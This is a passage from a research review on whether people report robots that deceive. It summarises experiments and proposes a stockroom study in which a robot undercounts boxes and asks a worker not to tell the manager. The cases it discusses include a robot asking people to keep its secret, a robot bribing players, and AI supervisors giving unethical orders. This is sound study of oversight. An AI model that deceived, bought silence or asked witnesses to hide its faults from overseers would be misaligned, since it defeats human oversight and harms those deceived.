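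Adults can feel something similar without believing that the robot minds. Gary (2014), in *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, showed 80 adults a four-minute video of Robovie working with a person on a shared task. Half read that the robot generated its own behaviour, and half that someone controlled it remotely. Those who thought it acted by itself attributed more agency to it, and this accounted for the extra credit they gave it for its ideas. In another of Gary's studies, 48 adults were more willing to say someone could treat Robovie unfairly if they thought it acted by itself, but they also said it could not experience unfairness.

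Giving a robot credit for an idea is a long way from covering up for it. Still, Gary's results suggest that perceived agency can lead people to feel they owe a robot something as well as to blame it. These two effects could cancel out. Suppose that each standard deviation of perceived mind adds 0.4 standard deviations of blame and 0.4 of loyalty. Suppose also that each standard deviation of blame raises willingness to report by 0.2, and each standard deviation of loyalty lowers it by 0.2. The total effect of perceived mind on reporting is then

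(0.4 × 0.2) − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.

The figures are invented, but a researcher who found no relation between perceived mind and reporting could not conclude that perceived mind makes no difference without measuring blame and loyalty separately.

### Fairness against loyalty

Reporting another person often means choosing between fairness to everyone and loyalty to the culprit. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) tested whether people who put fairness first are more willing to report. They asked 83 people questions such as whether they would rather be friends with someone impartial or someone devoted to family and friends. Participants then imagined witnessing seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to fatally stabbing someone. For each offence, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance,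 a close friend and a close relative.

People who preferred fairness to loyalty were more willing to report, and this preference accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in willingness (a correlation of .28). Neither value on its own reliably predicted their answers. People were also less willing to report a culprit who was closer to them, and average willingness fell from 5.3 for a stranger to 4.3 for a relative.

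To test cause and effect, Waytz and colleagues asked another 142 people to write three short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse, before rating the same offences. They then repeated the experiment with 151 people but told them that the essays and the offences belonged to separate studies, which made the purpose harder to guess. Only three people reported any suspicion. The table shows average willingness to report.

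| Culprit | First experiment, fairness essays | First experiment, loyalty essays | Second experiment, fairness essays | Second experiment, loyalty essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.48 | 5.37 | 5.29 | 5.17 |
| Acquaintance | 5.33 | 4.99 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| Close friend | 4.65 | 3.96 | 4.34 | 3.84 |
| Close relative | 4.44 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 3.45 |

Overall, people who had written about fairness were more willing to report, by 0.47 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second. The essays made almost no difference to whether people would report a stranger, and the most difference to whether they would report a relative. An appeal to the worker's loyalty should therefore have little effect if she regards the robot as a stranger, but it could matter if the robot has become something like a friend.

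These ratings record only what people said they would do, but the same researchers found a similar effect on actual reporting in their online marketplace experiment. In another of their studies, people who recalled reporting someone cited fairness as their reason, while those who recalled keeping quiet cited loyalty, though they could have been justifying their choices afterwards. In a newspaper article about this research, Waytz and colleagues caution that a five-minute writing task won't make government contractors leak confidential information.

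Loyalty can also favour reporting, depending on whom the witness is loyal to. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that would-be whistleblowers weigh their loyalties against one another as well as against fairness. They suggest that reminding employees of the larger groups they belong to, rather than the narrower ones, may make it easier to speak up. In the 2010 survey, federal employees who were more loyal to their organisation were less likely to report, presumably because the organisation had something to hide. In the stockroom, the organisation is losing boxes, so loyalty to it should make the worker more likely to tell the manager. To keep her silent, a bond with the robot would have to outweigh both that loyalty and her sense of fairness.

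### Robovie's secret

In *Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?* (2015), Kahn and colleagues tested whether people would protect a robot. Each of 81 adults interacted for 20 minutes with a laboratory tour guide, which was either the robot Robovie acting highly social, a human acting the same way, or Robovie acting in a more rudimentary way. The guide in every condition asked the participant to keep a secret, which for the social robot was a "personal" failing. The experimenter later asked participants directly about the secret, with the robot present.

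Of the people who met the highly social robot, 59 per cent kept its secret from the experimenter, compared with 67 per cent of those who met the human guide and 11 per cent of those who met the less social robot. These percentages are consistent with three groups of 27, which would mean that 16, 18 and 3 people kept the secret.

The difference between the two versions of Robovie is hard to explain by chance. The comparison with the human guide is much less certain. With groups this small, the true rate of secret-keeping could plausibly be up to 33 percentage points higher for the human or up to 18 points higher for the robot. So the experiment shows that many people will keep a robot's secret, but not that they keep it as readily as a human's.

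Kahn and colleagues attribute the result to the intimate and trusting relationships that people form with sociable robots. The researchers included no guide that confided a failing without asking for secrecy, so nobody can tell how many people would have kept quiet anyway out of tact. But about nine in ten people told the experimenter even when the less social robot asked them not to, so a request for silence evidently doesn't do much by itself. The request may be more persuasive from a robot that people have got to know, or the friendly tour may have been enough to keep them quiet without it.

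People may also have kept the secret because Robovie was in the room. Telling the experimenter meant exposing Robovie's failing in front of it, which could feel rude or embarrassing even to someone with no particular loyalty to the robot. A manager who asked about a delivery in her office, with the door closed, would remove that awkwardness. The researchers could have separated manners from loyalty by questioning half the participants in another room. If the bond mattered most, those participants should still have kept the secret.

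A confided failing is also quite different from a false stock record. It is not misconduct against the witness, and keeping quiet about it doesn't leave anyone with missing boxes. In Waytz and colleagues' terms, participants had a reason to be loyal but hardly any fairness reason to speak. Fewer people would probably protect a robot that was cheating someone. Robovie had also been friendly to the students in the prize experiment, yet most of them held it accountable once it had cost them money.

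The secret was hard to keep in one respect, however, because the experimenter asked about it directly. Anyone who wanted to protect Robovie had to dodge the question or lie to the person in charge, whereas a worker whose manager never asks can protect her robot by saying nothing. People willing to withhold an answer when questioned would be very unlikely to volunteer one, so unprompted reporting of equally trivial misconduct should be even rarer.

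### A robot that pays for a favour

In *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?*, Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues (2016) tested whether a robot could gain people's goodwill by letting them win money, whereas Robovie had offered only its company. Sixty people played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nao, a small humanoid robot, and earned 50 cents for each win. With half of them, the robot deliberately lost about one round in four by changing its hand after it had won or tied.

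The robot also spoke every fourth round, starting with the fourth, whether or not it was bribing the player and whether or not a bribe came in that round. It told some players directly, "I need your help later," and hinted to others, "Enjoy the extra money." After the game it asked every player to help with an extra task, describing black and white icons so that it could add them to its database. The researchers made this task boring on purpose and counted how many icons each person described before giving up.

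All but three people agreed to help, but those the robot had bribed described 5.5 icons on average, against 10.1 for the others (p = .022). Nearly all of that difference came from the direct version, in which bribed players described 3.7 icons and the others 13. When the robot only hinted, both groups described about seven. These groups had at most 15 people each, so the contrast needs repeating with a larger sample. If it holds up, a robot that openly expects something in return for a gift gets less help than one that gave nothing. "Don't tell the manager" is also an open request, so it might lose the robot some of the goodwill it depends on.

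Sandoval and colleagues report that people nevertheless liked the bribing robot more. The averages were 4.4 and 4.2 out of 5, a difference that was significant only after adjusting for other ratings. It is therefore safer to conclude that the free wins did not get the robot extra help than that people liked the robot more and still gave it no extra help.

One player's comment nonetheless matches the argument about minds and loyalty almost exactly. When the robot said it would want help later, this player thought it could "plan or think forward" and felt that it was relying on them, which created "a camaraderie between us". Others reacted differently. Of the 30 people the robot had bribed, 11 mentioned the extra wins in a computer questionnaire, and none of those 11 condemned the robot. Five were confused, two were disappointed, two thought the robot was kind and two felt they should return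 the favour.

Far fewer told the experimenter in person. In the final interview, the experimenter asked whether they had worked out the study's real aim, which gave them a chance to describe what the robot had done. Three of the 30 did, and all three called it strange behaviour or a malfunction. This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring reporting, and it seems to support the view that people cover for a generous robot.

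The silence may have other explanations. Several people had already typed their remarks into the questionnaire and may have seen no need to repeat them. People were also asked about the aim of the study rather than about cheating. Sandoval and colleagues suspect that some people kept quiet, or pretended to see a malfunction, so that they could keep the money. In a fair game, a player would win about 7 times out of 20 and earn about $3.30. With the robot's help, that would rise to about 11 wins and $5.60. But the researchers paid everyone at least $5, so the bribes were worth only about 60 cents. Greed explains the silence only if the players didn't know about the minimum or cared about very small sums.

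This robot gave the witness a share of the proceeds, as a cheating accomplice would. That makes it a poor model for a robot whose only appeal is friendship, because an observer can't tell whether the witness kept quiet out of self-interest or loyalty. A researcher could separate these motives by giving the extra money to a stranger. If players still said nothing, their own winnings would not explain their silence.

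### Unethical instructions from a machine

A request for silence is also an instruction to take part in wrongdoing. Four experiments with 1,701 participants tested how far people follow such instructions from an AI or a human supervisor. In one, 491 people played a human resources officer at a company in financial trouble and recommended a pay cut of between nothing and $5,000 for an employee. Their supervisor then told them to cut the salary by $4,151, on the grounds that single parents miss more days of work. The supervisor was a human specialist for some participants and a computer program for others. In both cases, the supervisor would decide the participant's promotions and pay rises.

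Two of the experiments, this one and another with real incentives, compared an AI supervisor with a human one. In both, people followed the AI's unethical instructions less than the human's. This counts against the idea that a robot can secure a witness's silence as easily as a colleague can. The stockroom robot has even less leverage than CompNet, because it doesn't decide whether the worker gets a promotion.

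The explanation for the difference is less damaging to the view. In the pay-cut experiment, the researchers found that people followed the AI less partly because they perceived it as having less of a mind. The other two experiments varied perceived mind directly, one with two AI supervisors and the other with two human ones. If people follow an AI less because it seems to have less of a mind, they should comply more with a robot that seems to have more of one, though still less than with a human they see as having a fuller mind.

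People who ignore an AI's unethical instructions also don't seem to do so because the instructions are unethical. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* that people also follow an AI supervisor less than a human one when it recommends doing the right thing, because they worry less about how it will judge them. They were more willing to follow the AI's advice when it was more humanlike, or when they were more inclined to see human qualities in things.

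That worry about being judged could also explain part of Robovie's success in getting people to keep its secret. A person who thinks a sociable robot is forming an opinion of her may keep its secret so that it doesn't see her as a telltale. She would no longer have that reason once the robot had left the room, whereas loyalty should last at least a while longer.

However, participants who followed the supervisor's instruction had to recommend harming Jamie Williams themselves, whereas the worker only has to do nothing while the robot causes the loss. People might refuse a machine's order to cut a single parent's pay but still agree to its request to say nothing about four boxes, because keeping quiet feels less like doing wrong.

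### A disagreeable robot of one's own

A bond with a robot could even lead people to treat it more harshly. People generally favour their own group, but they judge a member who breaks its norms more severely than an outsider who does the same, perhaps because the member makes the whole group look bad. Social psychologists call this the black sheep effect. In *The black sheep effect*, Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019) tested whether it applies to robots.

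Their participants, psychology students at Western Sydney University, tried to follow an object hidden under one of three shuffled cups on a screen. Two identical Nao robots gave them advice. The researchers told the students that psychologists at their own university had designed the software for "Psyc Bot" and engineers in Cape Town the software for "Eng Bot". A researcher actually controlled both robots from another room.

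This slight connection was enough to create a preference. In an initial experiment, 15 of the 18 students chose Psyc Bot when asked to pick a robot for a final task. In the main experiment, with 72 students, one robot was set to be right 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. The students didn't learn which answers were right, so they mostly noticed that one robot disagreed with them more often.

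When Psyc Bot was the disagreeable one, students rated it as less intelligent, trustworthy, warm and humanlike than Eng Bot. They also placed their chairs further from it, on average 151 centimetres away, compared with 134 for Eng Bot. Steain and colleagues conclude that the students treated their own group's robot as a black sheep.

The distances don't show this clearly. Every student met one robot that disagreed often and one that disagreed less, so a student who just disliked disagreement would also have moved away from Psyc Bot and towards Eng Bot. A fairer comparison is between the distances students kept from each robot when it was disagreeable. Going by the overall averages, they sat about 151 centimetres from a disagreeable Psyc Bot and about 144 from a disagreeable Eng Bot, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

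During the game, however, frequent disagreement made the students less likely to take advice from Eng Bot but had no significant effect on how often they took it from Psyc Bot. It also didn't change which robot they chose for other tasks. So they seem to have rated their own group's robot more harshly but been more patient with it when deciding whether to rely on it.

Disagreeing about where an object is hidden isn't misconduct, and a student who sits further from a robot hasn't reported it to anyone. But the difference between how people rate a robot and what they decide matters for the stockroom, where the robot is on the worker's own team. She might think less of the robot after a short count and still accept its figures the next day, which would leave the manager with nothing to investigate.

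## Studies that measure perceived mind or intent together with reporting

The students in Steain and colleagues' study rated a disagreeable robot harshly but kept taking its advice, so a study of reporting needs to record both what witnesses think of a robot and what they do. No published experiment seems to have recorded both when a robot deceives someone. In such an experiment, a robot would mislead someone, with or without a request for secrecy, and researchers would record whether each witness thought the robot meant to mislead and whether they told anyone.

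Several experiments come close to measuring both whether people think a robot means to deceive them and whether they report it. Heimann Saadon and colleagues recorded who suspected the two lamps of plotting, and Yasuda and colleagues recorded who thought a cheating robot had intentions, but neither team measured reporting. The study of Robovie's secret measured what people disclosed, but the secret deceived nobody. The experiment in which observers paid to flag instructions measured what people exposed, but the instructions came from humans.

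Other studies have measured blame or general impressions, but not reporting. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people who see a more humanlike mind in an AI blame it more for real-world transgressions. The study also asked about blame for the humans involved. If seeing a mind in the machine draws blame away from people, a witness might become more willing to report the robot and less willing to name the person who programmed it. In *Moral Behaviour Alters Impressions of Humans and Ais on Teams*, Shank, Dew and Sajjad (2024) used scenarios in which human or AI teammates cheated or behaved ethically. Unethical AIs came across as more powerful, and ethical humans as nicer. A witness who finds a cheating robot powerful might be more alarmed by it or more reluctant to cross it, so these impressions don't show whether she would report it.

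### Reporting a robot on one's own team

*Unethical Robot Teammates* (Au, Fraune and Wullenkord, 2023) is the closest available experiment. It measured reporting and perceived mind, but not perceived intent to deceive. People are generally more reluctant to report members of their own group to the authorities, and the study tested whether this reluctance extends to robots. The wrongdoer was a human or a robot, and belonged to the participant's own group or to another one. Participants could block or report others, and also rated them, including their mental capacities.

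The wrongdoer's group and whether it was a robot did not affect how likely participants were to report it. On its face, this counts against the predictions that people are less likely to report robots because they are only machines, or more likely to because robots can't be hurt. It also agrees with the flagging experiment, where observers were as willing to flag an instruction to an AI as one to a human.

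But finding no significant difference doesn't establish that people treat humans and robots the same. Suppose 100 people witness a robot's wrongdoing, another 100 witness a human's, and about half of each group report it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 14 percentage points either way. A study of this size could find no significant difference even if people were 10 percentage points less likely to report a robot.

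The absence of a group effect is more surprising, because group ties matter when humans report humans. Carnegie Mellon University's *In Organizations, Group Dynamics Influence Individuals’ Likelihood of Blowing the Whistle* (2022), a news item about a study of organisations, reports that cohesion made people less likely to blow the whistle on wrongdoers inside their group but more likely to blow the whistle on outsiders. But cohesion takes time to develop, and people who have just met their teammates may not feel enough of it to protect anyone. The stockroom worker has spent her mornings with her robot for a year, so she might be more protective of it than a participant in a short experiment.

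Participants did judge a wrongdoer from their own group more negatively, whether it was a human or a robot. This is the black sheep effect, which Steain and colleagues studied in cases of disagreement rather than wrongdoing.

So participants thought worse of wrongdoers in their own group but didn't report them more often. Opinions of a wrongdoer may have little influence on reporting, as the weak correlation in Fischer and Gollwitzer's hospital study would suggest. Or they may influence reporting, but loyalty cancels the effect. A participant might be angrier with a cheat on her own team and also less willing to report it. Reporting rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

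Ratings of mental capacity are also hard to interpret because participants give them after the wrongdoing, and they partly reflect it. Au and colleagues found that participants ascribed lesser mental capacities to human wrongdoers than to other humans, but they mention no such drop for robots in their summary of the findings. Swiderska and Kuester found that robots did lose some of their perceived mind when they harmed someone on purpose. If people reported wrongdoers with less perceived mind more often, a researcher couldn't conclude that seeing a mind in a wrongdoer protects it from being reported, because the bad behaviour could have caused both the low rating and the report.

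### Reporting the wrong robot

Some participants blocked or reported a robot or human that had done nothing wrong. In a note to their paper, Au and colleagues count 7 blocks and 9 reports of innocent robots, compared with 1 block and 2 reports of innocent humans. They say these numbers are too small to test for statistical significance.

A rough calculation supports this caution. It assumes that people had as many chances to report an innocent human as an innocent robot, and that each of the 11 mistaken reports came from a different person. If innocent robots and humans were equally likely to be reported, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would still occur about 7 per cent of the time. The blocks add little evidence, since the same people may have both blocked and reported.

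If the pattern is real, one possible cause is that participants confused one robot with another. Robots of the same model look alike, and a witness may remember that a robot did it without remembering which one. Participants blocked or reported innocent robots slightly more often when the wrongdoer was another robot (4 blocks and 6 reports) than when it was a human (3 blocks and 3 reports). But this confusion can't explain the cases in which the wrongdoer was human. Some participants may have distrusted robots from the start, or may have felt that a mistaken report would do a robot no harm.

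Witnesses may report guilty robots and guilty humans equally often but differ in how often they report innocent ones. In an invented example, 60 of 100 witnesses report a guilty robot, and 60 of another 100 report a guilty human. Fifteen witnesses in the first group also report an innocent robot, while three in the second report an innocent human. A report about a human therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being correct (60 out of 63), compared with 80 per cent for a report about a robot (60 out of 75). If a stockroom had two identical robots, a manager acting on a wrong report might send the honest one for repair and leave the deceptive one in use.

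A study of whether a secrecy request increases reporting should also record which robots people report. If the request made people suspicious of every robot in the building, they would file more reports, but the reports would be no more useful.

### How two effects can cancel out

A secrecy request that raises both suspicion and loyalty could leave the number of reports unchanged. Suppose that 75 per cent of witnesses report the robot if they judge the act deliberate, and 50 per cent do otherwise. Without the request, 30 per cent judge it deliberate, and the share who report is

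(0.30 × 0.75) + (0.70 × 0.50) = 57.5 per cent.

If the request raises the share who judge the act deliberate to 70 per cent, and does nothing else, reporting becomes

(0.70 × 0.75) + (0.30 × 0.50) = 67.5 per cent.

If the request also stops 10 of every 100 witnesses from reporting when they otherwise would have, reporting falls back to 57.5 per cent, the same rate as without the request. The table assumes that this lowers reporting by 10 points among both kinds of witness. All of these figures are invented.

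| | Judge it deliberate | Reporting among those who do | Reporting among the rest | Reporting overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 30% | 75% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Request changes only how witnesses judge the act | 70% | 75% | 50% | 67.5% |
| Request also silences some witnesses | 70% | 65% | 40% | 57.5% |

A researcher who compared only the overall rates in the first and last rows would find no difference, however many people took part. She might conclude that secrecy requests don't matter, even though this one changed the judgement of 40 in every 100 witnesses and stopped 10 from reporting. *Unethical Robot Teammates* could have found no effect of group or agent type for the same reason.

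Even without any cancelling, an experiment would have to be fairly large to detect the change. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 57.5 to 67.5 per cent, a study would need about 364 people per group, or 728 in total. Experiments with physical robots are usually much smaller. The study of Robovie's secret had about 27 people per group. With groups of that size, a researcher would have only about a 12 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point rise. The difference would have to be more than 30 points for the researcher to have a good chance of detecting it.

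### Why asking about intent doesn't prove mediation

The usual psychological test for mediation can indicate an effect that doesn't exist. In this case, a researcher would ask each witness whether she thought the robot meant to deceive, then check whether the request raised perceived intent and whether people who perceived intent reported more.

Suppose 100 workers see the short count. Thirty are suspicious by temperament and judge it deliberate whatever the robot says. Forty judge it deliberate only if the robot asks for silence, and the other thirty never do. Suspicious people tend to complain, so 75 per cent of them report the robot, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The workers' decisions to report don't depend on the request or on what they think the robot intended.

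Without the request, only the thirty suspicious workers judge the act deliberate, and 75 per cent of them report it, compared with 50 per cent of the other workers. With the request, forty more workers judge it deliberate, making seventy in all. On average, 22.5 of the suspicious workers and 20 of the newly convinced ones report it, so the reporting rate among those who see intent falls to 61 per cent. The rate among the rest is still 50 per cent, and the overall rate is 57.5 per cent with or without the request.

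A standard mediation analysis would give the wrong answer here. It would show that the request raises the share of people who see intent by 40 points, and that people who see intent are about 18 points more likely to report (the average of the two gaps, 25 and 11). Multiplying these gives a rise of about 7 points in reporting "through perceived intent". Since overall reporting didn't change, the analysis would also show the request lowering reporting by about 7 points in some other way. Neither effect is real, because the request changed only the workers' opinion of the robot.

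The mistake arises because the researcher randomly assigned the request but not the belief. Workers who see intent differ in temperament from those who don't, and those who see it only after a request differ from those who would have seen it without one. Asking about temperament and adjusting for it would help, but the researcher can adjust only for differences she measured.

The timing of the question about intent can also bias the results. A worker who is asked after the chance to report may give whichever answer justifies what she did. Asking her beforehand may prompt a report she would not otherwise have made.

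Lebrun and colleagues' experiment with cookies and money has the same weakness. They write in their subtitle that people reject free gifts from robots "because they infer bad intentions", but they could randomly assign only the offers, not what people inferred from them. A person who turned down the cookie because the offer confused her might later describe her confusion as suspicion.

### What people say they would report

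Most studies of whistleblowing ask people what they would do rather than staging any wrongdoing. In a 2005 meta-analysis that combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran found that characteristics of the person, the situation and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to people's intentions to report than to actual reporting. None of this research was about robots, but it suggests that a vignette study would overstate how much any one factor, including perceived intent, affects what people do.

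If only half of the people who say they would report the stockroom robot actually did so, the rates of 57.5 and 67.5 per cent would fall to about 29 and 34 per cent. Detecting this smaller, 5-point difference would take about 1,350 people per group, instead of the 364 needed to detect the 10-point difference.

This assumes that people overstate their willingness to report equally, whatever they think the robot was doing. They may overstate it more when they suspect deceit, because saying they would report a liar sounds more principled than saying they would report a dirty lens. Suppose that half of the people who suspect a fault say they would report it, and half do. Suppose also that 75 per cent of those who suspect deliberate deceit say they would report it, but only 50 per cent do. The vignette study would then find that a secrecy request raises stated willingness to report by 10 points,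 though the request would have no effect on a real witness.

Written scenarios are also likely to miss people's reluctance to report a robot they know. A robot in a story can ask the reader to keep quiet, but it has never greeted her by name and isn't standing beside her when the manager comes in. The request may therefore make her suspicious without giving her much reason to protect the robot. In the invented example above, readers would say they would report 10 points more often, while workers who knew the robot would report no more often than before.

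Survey questions about past behaviour, such as those given to federal employees in 2010, avoid some of this because respondents actually faced the choice. But few people have caught a robot deceiving someone at work, so researchers who want to study actual reports will probably have to stage the deceit.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

Researchers could separate suspicion from loyalty by letting some witnesses learn that the robot asked someone else to keep a secret. Suppose each participant works with a robot long enough to get to know it, then unpacks forty boxes in a mock stockroom. The robot logs thirty-six, and the loss falls on a charity. In one group, the robot only announces the count. In a second, the participant sees a message to the night shift on the robot's screen that says "Don't tell the manager about the four boxes." In a third, the robot says the same words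 to the participant.

The second group gets much the same evidence of concealment as the third, but the robot doesn't ask them for anything. Comparing the first two groups would therefore measure the effect of the evidence on reporting, and comparing the second with the third would measure the effect of being asked. Neither comparison would require mediation analysis. If the invented figures were right, 57.5 per cent would report in the first group, 67.5 per cent in the second and 57.5 per cent in the third. With 364 people in each group, or 1,092 in total, the chance of detecting both differences would still be somewhat below 80 per cent.

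One drawback of a message to the night shift is that participants might suspect other employees are involved, or leave it to them to speak up. The researchers could check the result with two more groups, both shown a display indicating that the robot registered forty boxes before it entered thirty-six. Nearly everyone should then think the robot entered the lower number deliberately. The robot would ask only one of these groups to keep quiet. Since the request could hardly make that group more certain, any fall in reporting would have to come mainly from the robot's appeal to them.

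Testing whether perceived intent itself affects reporting requires something that changes the belief and, as far as possible, nothing else. Half the participants might find a page in the robot's manual saying that the scanner sometimes skips torn labels, while the others find a page about charging the battery. Suppose the page on labels lowers the share who judge the short count deliberate from 70 to 30 per cent, and reporting falls by 10 points. If the page affected reporting only by changing this belief, then losing the belief made people

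10 / 40 = 25 percentage points

less likely to report. This figure applies to the people whose minds the page changed, and it depends on the "only". If the page made participants think that the manager already knew about the fault, for example, they would have another reason to stay silent. That is why the warning should come from a manual and not from an engineer in the same building, who might be about to fix it.

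The researchers should randomly assign a third of participants to be asked about intent before they have the chance to report, a third to be asked after that chance, and a third not to be asked at all. If people asked first report more often than those never asked, the question is prompting reports. If people asked afterwards see more intent than those asked first, reporting may be changing what they believe. The question should be open, such as "Why was the count short?", so that participants can name a fault or theft by a colleague.

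The measure of reporting also needs to distinguish participants who volunteer the problem from those who mention it only when asked. The manager could come in and chat for two minutes without mentioning the delivery, then ask whether everything went well, and finally ask how many boxes arrived. The researchers would note when each participant spoke up. For a random half of participants, the robot would leave the room first, to separate politeness toward the robot from loyalty to it.

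Finally, a second robot of the same model should work in the room and count correctly, and participants should be able to report to either the manager or a technician. The researchers would record which robot each participant named, whom she told, and whether she described a fault, a person's scheme or a lie.
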